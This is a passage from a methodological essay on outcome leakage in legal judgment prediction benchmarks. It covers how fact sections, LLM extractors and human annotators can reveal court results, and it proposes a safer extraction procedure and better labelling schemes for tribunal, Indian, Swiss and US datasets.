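Even a perfect cut between facts and analysis doesn't make the facts neutral. Niklaus and colleagues note that Swiss courts draft the facts together with the considerations, and often word them to support the reasoning. Court clerks told them that the facts take about 10% of the drafting time in most areas of law but 45% in penal law. The models also did best in penal law. On German-language cases, one model had a macro-F1 of 0.83 in penal law and 0.54 in public law. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that penal case law is more uniform and that the extra drafting may add useful information. But the extra time may also let clerks fit the facts more closely to the result, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

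Headings are less useful for UK tribunal decisions, because a judgment on several claims sometimes puts the result for each claim in that claim's own chapter. A program that deletes the last part of such a judgment would leave most of the results in place.

### Labelling sentence by sentence

Where headings fail, people or models can label individual sentences. For *AnnoCaseLaw* (Franzone, Sesodia and colleagues, 2025), three final-year law students highlighted passages in 471 American negligence opinions. A 2026 revision tested whether current models could reproduce the highlights when given the full opinion and written instructions. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for four of the five categories, leaving out relevant precedents.

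| Category | What the students marked | Sentences | Claude Opus 5 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Events before the lawsuit, including facts the court accepts or assumes | 10,848 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Procedural history | Earlier proceedings, including a lower court's ruling and reasons | 2,254 | 53.1 | 56.9 |
| Application of law to facts | The minimum reasoning needed to reach the decision | 5,164 | 54.3 | 50.7 |
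| Outcome | The present court's disposition | 1,015 | 77.1 | 79.9 |

Facts and outcomes are the easier categories to label, which helps benchmark builders. Labelling all 471 opinions cost about $84 with Claude Opus 5 and about $1 with Gemma. Only one student annotated each opinion, so the study does not measure how often human annotators agree. Some of the models' apparent errors may be sentences on which two lawyers would also disagree.

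A builder who uses labels like these should keep only the sentences marked as facts, rather than delete the marked reasoning from the whole opinion. The students marked reasoning only on whether the defendant owed a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the claimant was also negligent. More than two thirds of all sentences have no label, including any analysis of causation or damages, and deleting the marked reasoning would leave them in the input. Models also miss some of the reasoning the students marked. Claude Opus 5 found about 75% of it. Kimi K3 found 88%, but only by selecting 3.5 times as many sentences as the students had.

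Keeping only the facts also risks leakage, because any sentence that a model wrongly labels as a fact goes into the input. An F1 score doesn't show whether these sentences are harmless background or statements of the result, which matters more for leakage than the score itself.

### Facts-only datasets from India

*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* provides facts chosen by people alongside facts chosen by programs. Ten law students spent a year and a half marking factual passages in judgments of the Indian Supreme Court and High Courts. Senior lawyers settled doubtful cases, but again each judgment had one annotator and the paper reports no agreement figure. The students highlighted facts that "significantly influence judicial outcomes". Because a student who knows the ruling picks the facts that seem to have influenced it most, that instruction can add a second selection to the judge's own.

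To avoid hand annotation, the team also trained a classifier to sort sentences into facts and non-facts. It was right about 90% of the time, but that is less impressive than it sounds because 81.5% of the test sentences were non-facts. Suppose the classifier reads 1,000 sentences, of which 185 are facts, and mislabels 50 facts and 50 non-facts. The resulting "facts section" would contain 135 facts and 50 non-facts, so 27% of it would be non-facts.

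The stray sentences did not raise the prediction scores. XLNet, trained on facts that students had marked, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on student-marked facts and 0.58 on facts that the classifier had picked. But because XLNet was trained on clean facts, it had little chance to learn to recognize sentences that leak the outcome, so this is weak evidence that the classifier's output is safe for training.

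A third set of facts came from a legal search engine that automatically divides judgments into segments. The team warns that the segment labels are not fully reliable. XLNet scored 0.79 when trained and tested on these segments, but at most 0.56 when trained on the students' facts and tested on the segments. Training on the segments must have taught it something specific to them. That could be leaked results, although differences in the cases and the outcome mix could also contribute.

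*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) divides Indian appeal judgments more finely, using a program to give each sentence one of seven roles: facts, ruling by a lower court, argument, statute, precedent, the reasoning behind the decision, or ruling by the present court. The sentences labelled as facts would be a good basis for a facts-only input, but *Vichara* uses them only to work out who is appealing and what they want. A language model then lists every legal determination in the whole document, with its outcome and the court that made it. The system keeps the present court's determinations, adds the last sentence labelled as that court's ruling, and has a model summarise what the court granted or denied. The final "prediction" compares this summary with what the appellant wanted.

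The summary prompt includes an instruction not to say whether the appeal was granted or dismissed, but this makes little difference because the same prompt requests the "specific reliefs granted or denied". In the terms used earlier, Vichara identifies outcomes rather than forecasting them. With GPT-4o mini it reached a macro-F1 of 81.5 on 3,044 cases, but this score does not measure how well a model could do from the facts. The paper also tests the system with one stage removed at a time, but every version still reads the present court's own determinations.

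### Passages that do not separate cleanly

Some sentences contain both facts and analysis, so neither headings nor sentence labels can separate the two. Suppose Ms Doyle appeals successfully and a new tribunal rehears her unfair dismissal claim. The table goes through a compressed paragraph from the new tribunal's decision, using rules meant for a benchmark that tests rule application.

| Sentence | Rule | What the model receives |
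|---|---|---|
| "The first tribunal dismissed the claim, and the appeal tribunal ordered a rehearing." | Earlier result: put it in a separate field or drop it | Nothing in the facts |
| "Ms Doyle had supervised the night shift for six years." | Plain fact: keep it | The whole sentence |
| "After stock went missing, the manager carried out a hurried investigation lasting two days." | Fact mixed with evaluation: keep what a witness could have observed | "After stock went missing, the manager carried out an investigation lasting two days." |
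| "She said that she had reported a faulty scanner, and we accept her evidence." | Finding on disputed evidence: keep what the tribunal found, drop how it got there | "Ms Doyle had reported a faulty scanner." |
| "The evidence establishes that the manager never read the scanner's log." | Fact with a preface: cut the preface | "The manager never read the scanner's log." |
| "No reasonable employer would have dismissed her without reading the log, which the supplier had offered to send." | Fact inside the analysis: keep the fact, drop the legal test | "The supplier had offered to send the log." |
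| "The claim succeeds." | Result: use it only for the label | Nothing |

The word "hurried" has to be removed because it partly answers the legal question of whether the investigation was fair. "Lasting two days" can stay, since the employer's own records would show it. Santosh, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) ran into the same difficulty in *Towards Explainability and Fairness in Swiss Judgement Prediction* when legal experts marked which parts of the Swiss facts supported or opposed the ruling. The experts advised against marking whole sentences, because two parts of one sentence can support opposite outcomes. They also read the entire judgment before marking anything, since the same fact can help either side depending on how the court interprets it.

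Findings on disputed evidence need careful wording when they go against a party. Watson and colleagues list "respondents failed to" among the phrases that imply an outcome, but replacing such a phrase with a plain denial can change the finding. If a tribunal wrote that "she failed to establish that anyone else held a key", it found only that she had not proved this, not that nobody else held one. Rewriting the sentence as "There is no evidence that anyone else held a key" removes the tone of failure without adding a finding.

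Under the AnnoCaseLaw instructions, annotators follow the court on disputed evidence. They treat testimony as fact if the court relied on it, and leave out a minority of witnesses whom the court did not follow and evidence it ruled inadmissible. This suits a rule-application benchmark but would leak the result in one that simulates forecasting. There, the input should include Ms Doyle's claim that she reported the scanner, and the employer's denial if the judgment records it.

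Cutting a decision at its headings loses any facts that first appear in the analysis, such as the supplier's offer, which may be essential to the result. The AnnoCaseLaw annotators therefore mark new facts wherever they occur. But a court tends to raise a fact in its analysis because it matters to the ruling, so adding these facts reveals more about which ones the judge thought important. A sensible compromise is to add such a fact only when the legal question can't be answered without it, and to apply the same rule to wins and losses.

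The AnnoCaseLaw instructions exclude prefaces such as "the evidence establishes that" from the annotators' highlights, along with labels such as "defendant" and "appellant" where possible. The 2026 revision matches the highlights to whole sentences for scoring. A builder who assembles the facts from those sentences will bring back the prefaces and party labels, and a model can infer from "appellant" who lost in the court below.

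A forecasting benchmark can include earlier rulings that the intended user would know about, in a separate field that names the court and the date. A rule-application benchmark usually doesn't need them, and in Ms Doyle's case the first tribunal's dismissal suggests the wrong result. Both kinds of benchmark must leave out the present court's comments on earlier rulings, because the word "wrongly" in "The first tribunal wrongly dismissed the claim" reveals the answer. Swiss Supreme Court judgments often focus on the small part of the lower court's decision that may be wrong, so the lower court's own judgment is a safer source than the higher court's summary.

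Sorting rulings by court name isn't enough. In Nair and Anish's worked example, the court is reviewing its own earlier dismissal of the same appeal, so "This Court" made both rulings and only the dates distinguish them.

The lower court's name can affect predictions even when that court's ruling is absent. Santosh and colleagues replaced the name in the facts with those of other courts, changing nothing else, and some of the models' predictions reversed. The name averaged seven words in texts of about 350. This isn't outcome leakage, because the parties know which court they are appealing from. But a benchmark builder who wants to test reasoning from the facts should remove the name, because the model may otherwise base its predictions on the court instead of the case.

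## Extracting facts with a language model without passing on the result

Picking out facts by hand is slow, so benchmark builders often give each decision to a language model and ask it for the facts. This model, the extractor, can leak the outcome even when the judge's facts section reveals very little.

Suppose an extractor receives the full decision in Ms Doyle's case and has to summarise the facts in about 80 words. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece can depend on the whole input, so the ruling can influence even the first sentence. The decision runs to thousands of words. The extractor has to drop nearly all of them, and what the tribunal treated as important is a natural guide to what to keep. It may also reuse the judge's phrases. The summary might read:

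> Ms Doyle, a warehouse supervisor, lost her job after stock went missing. Her manager interviewed three colleagues and carried out a reasonable investigation. She failed to establish that anyone else held a key.

The tribunal assessed the reasonableness of the investigation in its analysis, but the summary presents it as a fact, with no heading to show where it came from. The summary also omits her account of the faulty scanner, which the tribunal rejected.

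### One prompt for the facts and the result

*The CLC-UKET Dataset* used GPT-4-turbo to extract eight items from each tribunal decision in a single reply: the facts, the claims, the statutes, the precedents, the outcome in words, the outcome as one of four labels, the detailed orders and the essential reasons. The published prompt's only wording for the facts is "facts of the case", with no instruction to leave out the outcome. The instruction to "stick strictly to the text contents" may discourage invention but does not prevent leakage, because the outcome is in the text.

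Watson and colleagues, who reused these fact summaries in 2026, write that the original prompting "was designed to exclude outcome statements". In the 2024 paper, the team describes a different exclusion. They gave the prediction model only two of the eight fields, the facts and the claims. This withholds the outcome field from the prediction model, but GPT-4 could still write the outcome into the facts field.

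The two accounts are compatible if "designed to exclude" means only that the separate fields gave GPT-4 somewhere else to put the result. All five people who wrote the 2024 paper also worked on the 2026 one, so they may know of steps the appendix omits. But the appendix presents its text as the final prompt, and anyone who reuses the summaries should assume that nobody told GPT-4 to leave out the outcome.

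Asking for facts and outcomes in separate fields is weak protection against leakage. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, who developed a closely related prompt for the same tribunal, found that dividing the request into sections made GPT-4 distinguish more clearly between facts, outcomes and reasons. Yet their sample outputs contain leaks. In one case, an employer never responded to a claim for unpaid wages. The facts field includes the statement that "The Claimant was owed wages", and the reasons field gives the same finding as the ground for the award. In another, the claims field includes the fact that a claim "was dismissed upon withdrawal". The claims field is also part of the prediction input, so a result there leaks the outcome just as one in the facts field would. A third extract, about a teacher who said he had to work beyond the statutory limit on hours, contains only his allegations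 and no findings.

A builder therefore can't judge a prompt from one or two good examples. A high accuracy score is also little reassurance about leakage. A legal expert checked GPT-4's output for 260 decisions and accepted the facts field as correct and complete in 94.2% of them. "The Claimant was owed wages" passes that test, even though it reveals the result, because the tribunal did find that he was owed wages. In the later audit by Watson and colleagues, annotators flagged about a quarter of the test claims as leaking.

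Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues found that GPT-4 often included facts and claims from earlier rulings in the same dispute, especially when the new judgment dealt only with costs or compensation. Their prompt therefore also told it to keep to "the specific court decision" and to leave out claims that an earlier decision had settled. The published CLC-UKET prompt has no such instruction. Without one, the facts extracted for a compensation hearing can easily include the earlier ruling that the claimant won.

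Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues also tried to get GPT-4 to separate substantive facts (events before the tribunal proceedings) from procedural facts (what the parties did during them), but failed and accepted either kind. Whether a revealing procedural fact reached the facts field was therefore largely a matter of chance. For example, rule 21 lets a tribunal decide without hearing an employer who has not responded. Of the 26 decisions that applied it, GPT-4 mentioned the rule in the facts of only nine. A forecasting benchmark may include the missing response, since the claimant would know about it before the ruling, but it should then do so in every such case.

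This failure is now mostly of historical interest, because it involved a 2023 model and the team did not publish the wording of its failed attempts. The AnnoCaseLaw results for 2026 models suggest that the task is now feasible but still hard, since Claude Opus 5 identified procedural history much less reliably than facts.

### Two published extracts

The CLC-UKET paper prints the facts and claims for two cases. The first is the Employment Tribunal's *Mr B Shaw v The Insolvency Service and Others* (2017), in which a business adviser claimed a redundancy payment and won. According to the extract, Mr Shaw was 70 when he lost his job, had "8 complete years" of continuous employment and earned £496 a week. The extract also records that two of his employers were insolvent and that he had never worked for another of the respondents.

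A statutory redundancy payment depends on age, complete years of service and weekly pay, so the extract contains the main figures for calculating the award. A tribunal that had rejected the claim, for example because the claimant had applied too late, would have had little reason to include them. The figures therefore suggest that the claim succeeded, even though a filter for words like "succeeds" would remove nothing from the extract.

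It is harder to say whether each of these facts is a leak. Mr Shaw knew his age, start date and pay before he made the claim, and a forecasting benchmark built from claim forms could include them. The choice of which facts to extract reveals more about the outcome than any single figure does. The extract also states as fact that his employment transferred from one company to the next under TUPE, the rules that protect employees when a business changes hands, and that his service was therefore unbroken. Those are legal conclusions, and if an employer had disputed them, they would settle part of the case.

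The second extract comes from *Mr P Soennecken v Otis Ltd*, which the Employment Tribunal decided in November 2018. Mr Soennecken, a lift engineer, freed two people from a stuck lift without his protective equipment or a barrier across the gap. Otis dismissed him for gross misconduct, and he lost his claims of unfair and wrongful dismissal.

The extract ends with the statement that Mr Lampe "upheld the decision to dismiss". Mr Lampe was an Otis director who heard the engineer's internal appeal nine months before the tribunal hearing, so the sentence is a legitimate fact in any kind of benchmark. A filter that deletes every sentence containing "upheld" would remove it, and a careless person or machine could mistake it for the tribunal's ruling. An extractor can prevent the confusion by writing "Mr Lampe, a director at Otis, rejected his internal appeal".

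A more serious problem appears when one compares the extract with the full decision. GPT-4 copied most of its sentences almost word for word from the judge's findings of fact, but it left a good deal out:

| In the decision | In the extract | Whom the missing part helps |
|---|---|---|
| He used no barrier, but two shop employees kept the public away and he partly covered the gap himself | Only that he used no barrier | Claimant |
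| He told the passengers off for damaging the lift, and they complained | The complaint; his manner appears only in a list of allegations | Claimant |
| He had worked for Otis since 1990 | No start date | Claimant |
| The judge could not tell whether his training covered this kind of rescue | Nothing | Claimant |
| Otis gave him the notes of a second witness interview only after deciding to dismiss him | Nothing | Claimant |
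| He did not use the most reliable procedure for isolating the lift from the power supply | Nothing | Employer |
| The investigator visited the site twice, watched camera footage and interviewed him and a witness | Only that an investigation took place | Employer |

The second omission changes the meaning of what remains. In the decision, "This resulted in the passengers complaining" follows the account of the telling-off. In the extract, it follows a sentence about him repairing the lift, so the passengers seem to have complained about his work. One of the agreed issues in the case was whether any customer had complained that the rescue was unsafe, and the judge found that the complaint was originally about how he had spoken to the passengers. An extractor can therefore distort a disputed fact even when it uses only the judge's own words.

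Most of these omissions hurt the losing side, as one would expect if GPT-4 had summarized the facts to fit the result. But two hurt the winning side, and one decision can't establish a pattern. Running the extractor twice on the same decisions, once on the full text and once with the ruling and analysis removed, would test this directly by showing how many of each party's facts each run keeps. If using the full text consistently leaves out more of the losing parties' facts, the extractor is adding its own selection to the judge's.

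Shortening the facts can also lower scores. The CLC-UKET summaries average only about 80 words, and the team warns that they may omit facts that decided the outcome, such as how late a claimant filed. Leakage can raise a score on such summaries and missing facts can lower it, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

### Excluding the ruling by category

The extractor used for the first version of the Stanford corpus of American legal outcomes let information about outcomes into the facts field. Besides the verdicts and awards already mentioned, Spangher and colleagues found back pay and accounts of fee disputes and post-trial proceedings there.

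The team collected the ten worst fact blocks from each part of the corpus, along with counts of the words that leaked the outcome, and used them to write a new prompt. The prompt defined facts as the narrative of what happened before the ruling and excluded everything that happened at or after it. The team revised the prompt over six rounds, using a separate leak judge to decide when to stop, and then filtered the output with search patterns.

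Excluding events by when they happened is probably more reliable than listing forbidden words. A list containing "verdict" and "dismissed" would miss "the jury returned $40,000" and would flag the lift engineer's dismissal, which happened long before he went to the tribunal. Sorting by time handles both correctly, but it works less well for findings. When a tribunal writes that Ms Doyle "failed to establish that anyone else held a key", who held a key is a fact from before the ruling, but her failure to establish it is part of the ruling. The prompt needs a separate instruction for such sentences.

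AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 between the two versions, but the prompt and the selection of opinions both changed, so the fall can't be attributed to either change alone. The 0.78 also comes from a single area of law. Isolating the prompt's effect would require running the old and new extractors on the same opinions, with the same labels and the same training-test split.

### Facts invented for empty forms

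The redesigned extractor also created a leak that the original documents did not contain. The team read 60 cases by hand, 20 from each of three areas. In one area, the extractor had invented 5 of the 20 fact blocks. The source documents for those five were consent-remand forms, short court orders by which the parties agree to send a case back for a new decision. The forms contained no facts, so the extractor produced a story from a template. Four of the five cases had the positive label.

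Invented facts can reveal a result without mentioning it. Suppose an extractor receives a one-line judgment that dismisses a claim because the claimant withdrew it. The judgment gives no facts about the dispute, so the extractor invents some and writes, "The claimant worked for the respondent and alleged that she had suffered unfair treatment." This sentence favours neither side, but if the extractor writes such sentences mainly for withdrawn claims, a model can learn that vague, stock phrasing predicts a loss. Checking the original judgments for leaks would not catch this, because the phrasing appears only in the extractor's output.

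Spangher and colleagues responded by removing cases that came from very short documents or consent orders. This took out 2,639 of 52,841 rows, or 5.0%, and 94% of the removed rows were positive. They then compared three kinds of model before and after the removal:

| Model | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|
| Word patterns in the text | 0.740 | 0.719 |
| Scores on written criteria, assigned by a language model | 0.641 | 0.630 |
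| Language model trained on the text | 0.784 | 0.782 |

Unlike the comparison with the first version, this one uses a single pool of cases, although removing rows also changes which cases the models are given. The word-pattern model's score fell the most, which makes sense if the invented blocks shared a template. The score for the written criteria fell too little to interpret, because the team estimates the random variation in its model-assigned scores at about 0.02. The strongest model's score hardly changed, so a builder who checked only the best score would have missed the problem.

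The removal may not have caught every invented block. A quarter of the sample (five of 20 blocks) was invented, but the team removed only a twentieth of the rows. If 5% of all blocks were invented, only about one in 400 random samples of 20 would contain five or more. Either the sample was unusual, or the extractor also invented facts for documents that the removal rule did not cover. Reading another 50 or 100 blocks from the cleaned pool would help show which.

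Any processing step that differs between outcomes can create a leak in the same way, even if every word it produces is harmless. For a separate corpus of patent claims, the team assembled pieces of evidence for each claim and usually placed the one the examiner had cited at the end. Its position alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.872.

People can introduce a similar fault. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors, who either bring charges or drop the case on one of three grounds. When the facts in a document were too brief to support the decision, two legal experts made "minimally necessary additions" so that the facts matched the conclusion. The team told them to preserve the original meaning, and screened the facts for leaks. But an expert who adds facts to fit a known result is doing what critics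 suspect judges of doing. It would be safer to leave such cases out.

### A safer procedure

These failures suggest a way to set up the extraction, but only two parts of it are supported by test results. When the ruling was excluded by category, the Stanford leak judge found no genuine leaks, and removing documents without facts lowered the scores above. The other steps are inferred from how the leaks arise, although some projects already use them for other purposes.

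The builder should first remove the ruling and the analysis from the decision, so that the extractor never receives them. *ReaKase-8B* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 only the background section of Canadian federal decisions and asked for a 50-word summary. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), which covers Singapore law, looked for headings such as "Facts", "Background", "Introduction" and "Dispute", kept up to 3,000 words and requested a summary of two or three sentences without "procedural and rhetorical detail". Both projects help lawyers find precedents, where a leaked result does much less harm, so they show that the technique is practical but not that it stops leakage.

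Builders who adapt these designs should exclude introductions from the factual sections, because introductions often announce the result. They should also ask for a full list of facts instead of a summary, because a 50-word limit forces the extractor to choose which facts matter. In the lift engineer's case, keeping only the section headed "Facts" would have left nineteen paragraphs with no ruling on his claims, but it would have lost his clean disciplinary record and the passengers' wait of nearly two hours, both of which the judge mentions only in the analysis. A builder who needs such facts can add them afterwards under the rule from the previous section, but should not give the extractor the whole analysis to find them.

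Facts and labels should come from separate calls to the model, with no shared conversation. The call for facts receives only the factual part of the decision, and the call for the label receives the order. Watson and colleagues used separate prompts for extracting claims and labelling outcomes, but did not compare this with a single prompt. The Stanford patent work offers indirect support. At one stage, its program divided up the text of a patent claim according to the examiner's reason for rejecting the claim. The team dropped this method as label leakage because part of the outcome was shaping the input.

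The extractor should also cite a supporting passage for every fact. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a project on criminal-court opinions, used a model to extract the factual parts, with instructions to omit legal evaluations, and then a program to align the output with the original text. A benchmark builder can similarly number the sentences in each decision and have the extractor cite those numbers. A program can check that the cited sentences exist, and a person or second model can check a sample for whether they support the facts.

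This step should catch most invented facts, because they have no source sentence to cite. It won't catch leaks of the outcome, since a sentence like "We did not accept that evidence" does appear in the decision. It also wouldn't reliably catch the misplaced complaint in the lift case, where every word had a source. The cited passages should stay out of the benchmark's input because they contain the judge's wording.

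The extractor should be allowed to report that a decision gives no facts. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues counted this as a correct answer, and GPT-4 sometimes gave it. Models may still try to fill a gap. When one tribunal decision gave no reasons, GPT-4 noted this but then added what "can be inferred" about them from the award. The builder should therefore remove obviously empty documents before extraction. The builder should also record how many wins and losses are lost at this stage, because the Stanford removals were so heavily positive that they changed the balance of outcomes.

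A second extractor can find some of the remaining errors. Lu and colleagues ran a rule-based program and a language model on the same documents and sent every disagreement to human reviewers, who also looked for reasoning or conclusions among the facts. But both extractors can copy the same leak, so agreement doesn't prove that the text is clean. For example, a stock sentence in these prosecutors' decisions says that the evidence is sufficient, which rules out one of the four outcomes, dropping the case for lack of evidence. The team used the language model GLM-5.1 to flag such sentences and left the final decision to legal experts. Any filter on tribunal facts should likewise only flag sentences for review, or it will delete harmless ones about internal appeals.

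The following prompt combines these ideas for a benchmark that tests rule application. It is a starting point, and nobody has tested this exact wording.

> The numbered sentences below come from the factual part of a tribunal decision. List every fact about the dispute, one per line, in date order. After each fact, give the numbers of the sentences that support it. Keep facts that help either side. Keep qualifications. For example, if a worker used no barrier but a colleague kept people away, report both. If someone other than this tribunal made a decision, such as a manager who rejected an appeal, name that person's role. Where the parties disagreed about events, state what the tribunal found, without saying whose evidence it believed or why. If it found only that a party had not proved something, write "There is no evidence that ...". Leave out anything this tribunal decided about the claims,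 including orders, awards and costs. Also leave out earlier rulings in the same dispute, settlements, withdrawals, anything that happened after the ruling, arguments about the law, and opinions on whether someone acted reasonably or fairly. Use only the sentences below. If they contain no facts about the dispute, reply "No facts stated" and nothing else.

In Ms Doyle's case, the output should include the three interviews and the line "There is no evidence that anyone else held a key", but not the claim that the investigation was reasonable. For a benchmark that simulates forecasting, the third paragraph has to change so that the extractor reports each side's account as that side's account and leaves out what the tribunal found. The extractor can only report what the decision contains, and a judge may describe the losing side's account in a single sentence.

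Mr Shaw's facts would pass through this prompt almost unchanged. His age, dates of employment and pay are plain facts with supporting passages, but they would still look like the inputs to an award. A benchmark builder could remove ages and pay from every case, but the model being tested might need them in a redundancy claim. No extraction prompt can restore the facts that a judge would have recorded if the case had gone the other way.

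## Assigning outcome labels and using human annotators

Human annotators who have read the ruling can leak the outcome in the same way as an extractor, through the facts they choose and the words they use. Someone who knows that Ms Doyle lost might mention that the stock went missing on her shift and leave out her six years of service. But somebody has to read the ruling to set the outcome label, so the usual solution is to have one person set the label and another write up the facts.

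### Hindsight in human summaries

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think that a known result was more predictable than it was. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) describes it as robust across many materials and tasks. In one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people put the probability of the actual outcome at about 61% under hindsight instructions and 50% under foresight instructions. Participants who first answered in hindsight lowered their average estimate from 59% to 49% when the researchers then asked for a foresight judgment.

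That last result suggests that telling annotators to disregard the ruling might help, though perhaps less with summaries than with probability estimates. A person can deliberately lower a probability because it is a single number, but an annotator writing a summary makes dozens of small choices about what to include and may not notice making them.

Psychologists have studied the bias in several fields, including legal decision-making, and a review cited in *Complexity in simulation-based education* found over 800 articles on the bias. Even so, no published experiment appears to have tested whether people summarise a case differently when they know who won. The closest work is probably *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), which had language models summarise court decisions for different legal roles, such as a defence attorney. Human raters scored how well each summary covered the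 key facts, from 1 to 7, and whether it favoured one side. The study varied whom the summary was for but not what the summariser knew. Its rating form would suit an experiment in which one group of annotators summarised full decisions and another group summarised the same decisions with the ruling and analysis removed.

Judges sometimes publish facts that weigh against their decision. The judge in the lift engineer's case recorded several facts that helped the engineer, who lost. *LAR-ECHR* (2024), a benchmark of legal arguments from Strasbourg, therefore overstates the bias when it claims in its limitations section that judges publish only the facts that support their decision, at least as a general rule.

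### The Oyez summaries

Two benchmarks rely on summaries from Oyez, a website about the US Supreme Court. *JUSTICE* (Alsayed, Syed and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict which party won, and describes them as "absolute, neutral facts" written by the court clerk. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) uses 3,299 Oyez cases to test whether models can check everyday claims about the law, and attributes the summaries to legal experts.

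At least some of the writers were law students. According to a blog post by Cornell's Legal Information Institute, which had just become a co-owner of the site, paid students from Chicago-Kent summarised the facts of each new case when the Court agreed to hear it, and the opinions once they came out (reprinted in Price, 2016, *Research Tools*).

This timing reduces the risk of leakage in recent summaries, because a student who writes before the ruling can't reveal the outcome. The podcast feed *Supreme Court Oral Arguments* also carries Oyez facts in its episode descriptions, and it adds episodes as soon as the recordings appear, normally months before the decision. But Oyez also covers cases as old as *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and whoever summarised those could have known the result. Editors may also have revised recent summaries after the ruling.

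Nobody seems to have published an audit of the Oyez facts for leakage, and Alsayed and colleagues don't report one. In CaseFacts, two annotators checked the claims a model had generated from the summaries, and an attorney reviewed 50 of those claims, but nobody checked the summaries. The summaries can reveal the result without harming CaseFacts, because its task is to check statements about what the Court decided, but they must not reveal it if they are reused for prediction. An easy first audit would compare the current text with copies saved before the ruling, such as the podcast descriptions, and then test older and newer cases separately.

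### Separating the labeller from the readers

Watson and colleagues divided the work on their 1,128 test claims between people who saw different texts. One expert read the full judgment, assigned each claim a legal category and chose its outcome from a list of eleven. The expert also recorded whether the judgment made the outcome clear.

Two law PhD students specialising in employment law saw only the extracted facts and the short description of the claim. For each claim, they predicted a win, a loss or another outcome, marked whether the text revealed the result, and noted whether the facts had been relevant. They worked independently and, under the guidelines, were not to search for the case online. At the suggested minute and a half per claim, each would need about 28 hours.

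The students' opinion on leakage is useful because they had roughly the same information about the case as the models. Someone who already knows the result may see hints in harmless sentences. But a reader who doesn't know it can't tell whether an apparent leak is correct, since "the claim was struck out" might refer to another claim or an earlier ruling. It would make sense for the labeller to check the marked passages afterwards.

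Blinding also requires removing anything that would help an annotator look up the judgment, such as the case identifier. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* notes in its limitations section that its models and human predictors could have inferred the year of the decision from this identifier.

For 25.6% of the claims, at least one of the two students marked a leak, but it is unclear what kind of leakage this counts. The guidelines asked whether the text "explicitly revealed" the outcome, and said that "None", the option for texts that did not explicitly state it, would be the most common answer. Yet the paper describes the marked claims as containing "explicit or implicit leakage" and reports that the annotators' review helped to distinguish the two. The form could not have separated explicit from implicit leaks, because its options recorded only whether the leak was in the facts, the claim description,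 both or neither.

If the students followed the guidelines, the 25.6% covers only explicit leaks, and many of the supposedly clean claims may contain phrases like "failed to establish". If they also marked implicit leaks, each had to decide alone what counted as one. The paper doesn't report how often the two students agreed.

Counting a claim as leaking when either student marked it also raises the total. If each student independently mismarked 5% of the claims that don't leak, nearly 10% of those claims would be counted as leaking. Claims from the same judgment also share one summary of the facts, so a single revealing sentence can add several claims to the total. The figure is a reasonable warning about this dataset, but a poor estimate of how many tribunal judgments leak.

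On a better form, annotators would first predict the result of the claim and rate their confidence. They would then answer separately whether the text states the result and, if not, whether anything in it suggests the result. They would copy out the words that state or suggest it. The benchmark's builder could then publish how many claims both annotators marked and how many at least one marked.

The labeller's decisions also need checking, because only one expert labelled each outcome in this study and the rate of label error is unknown. For *The Cambridge Law Corpus*, four annotators and a legal expert met periodically to discuss difficult cases and keep their coding consistent. The paper warns that readers sometimes struggle to tell which outcome the judge intended. Having a second person label even 100 claims would show how common such cases are.

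### Whole cases, single claims and partial wins

A benchmark builder can label each case as a whole or each claim separately. Case labels are cheaper, and they can be used to predict whether a claimant will get anything, which many claimants want to know. But they hide which claims succeeded, and a model can improve its score just by counting claims, since a case with more claims has more chances for at least one to succeed.

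Suppose a benchmark labels a case as a win if the claimant won at least one claim, and each claim independently has a 40% chance of success. A case with one claim is then labeled a win 40% of the time, and a case with three claims 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the time. A model could score well just by counting the claims.

Spangher and colleagues ran into this problem in a different corpus of public comments on proposed American regulations. They first counted a comment as successful if any of the agency's matched responses recorded a change. The number of matched responses alone predicted this label with a score of 0.695, compared with 0.589 when the label followed the majority of the responses. The team stopped using the first label.

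Either design needs a rule for partial wins. In *Vichara*, Nair and Anish tell the model to answer 1 if the court "fully or partially granted" what the appellant wanted, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, Ms Doyle's whole case would count as a success because she won her holiday pay, even though she lost the claim about her job. Labelling each claim separately solves most of this problem, but a claimant can still win a claim and receive only a fraction of the money she asked for. The Cambridge annotators recorded the general outcome (who succeeded) separately from the detailed outcome (what one party owes the other), which lets later users decide how large a win must be to count.

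### Settlements, withdrawals and procedural endings

Benchmarks treat settlements in incompatible ways. Watson and colleagues count a settled claim as a loss, while ClassActionPrediction counts it as a win. Lera and colleagues treat settlement as a separate outcome, and the Stanford team drops settled cases from its legal corpus. A model that learned one of these rules would do badly under another, even if its legal analysis was correct.

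Counting settlements as losses is particularly hard to defend if the score is meant to help claimants. An employer who expects to lose has a reason to settle, so some of the strongest claims may end in settlement. The guidelines also tell the labeller to choose "withdrawn" when a claimant withdrew because of a settlement. Both codes become losses, so this doesn't change the final label, but it prevents anyone from separating settled claims from other withdrawn claims later.

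The Clearinghouse, a database of American civil-rights cases, has a more useful scheme. It records whether relief came from a court order or a settlement, and has separate values for no relief, no relief yet and unknown. The "no relief yet" value matters because an unfinished case can be mistaken for a lost one.

The guidelines of Watson and colleagues also cover procedural endings. A claim counts as lost if the tribunal rejects it for lateness or strikes it out, and as won if the claimant succeeds because the employer never responded. Claims that may proceed to another hearing, postponed decisions and requests for more evidence are labelled "other", a category that makes up 11.7% of the dataset.

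The judge's words are an unreliable guide to these codes. A tribunal may write that a claim "is dismissed" after hearing all the evidence, but the correct code is then "failed on merits", because the guidelines reserve "dismissed" for procedural failures. When a judgment gives no reason for a result, the labeller has to assume that the tribunal decided on the merits, so selecting only the merits codes will also include some procedural rulings.

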